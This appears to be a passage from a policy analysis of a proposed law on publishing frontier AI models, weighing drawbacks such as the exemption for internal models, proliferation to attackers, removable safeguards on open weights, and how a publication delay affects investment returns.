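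The exemption for internal models is a larger weakness. A company could keep its best model private, use it to write software or design drugs, and sell only the results. It could also use the model to develop the next one. "Pacing the Frontier" calls for the ability to slow this kind of automated research. Lawyers would argue over whether a service for selected customers counts as an offer to the public. Gold wants to weaken the leading companies, but this law might increase their private lead over everyone else.

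Proliferation is the most serious drawback. Attackers would get each new public model on the same day as everyone else, so defenders would lose their head start of roughly six months in hacking, except where a company had first shared the model privately. Users could remove the safeguards that now make Claude models harder to misuse than GLM-5.3. If the law also covered models already on sale, open-weight models would match the public frontier at the start of a 12-month pause rather than six months into it. Released weights could not be recalled, even if the law were later repealed.

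Delaying publication would protect defenders but remove most of the pressure on investment. With a 12-month delay, the developer in the example would earn back its $1 billion more than three times over before it had to publish anything.
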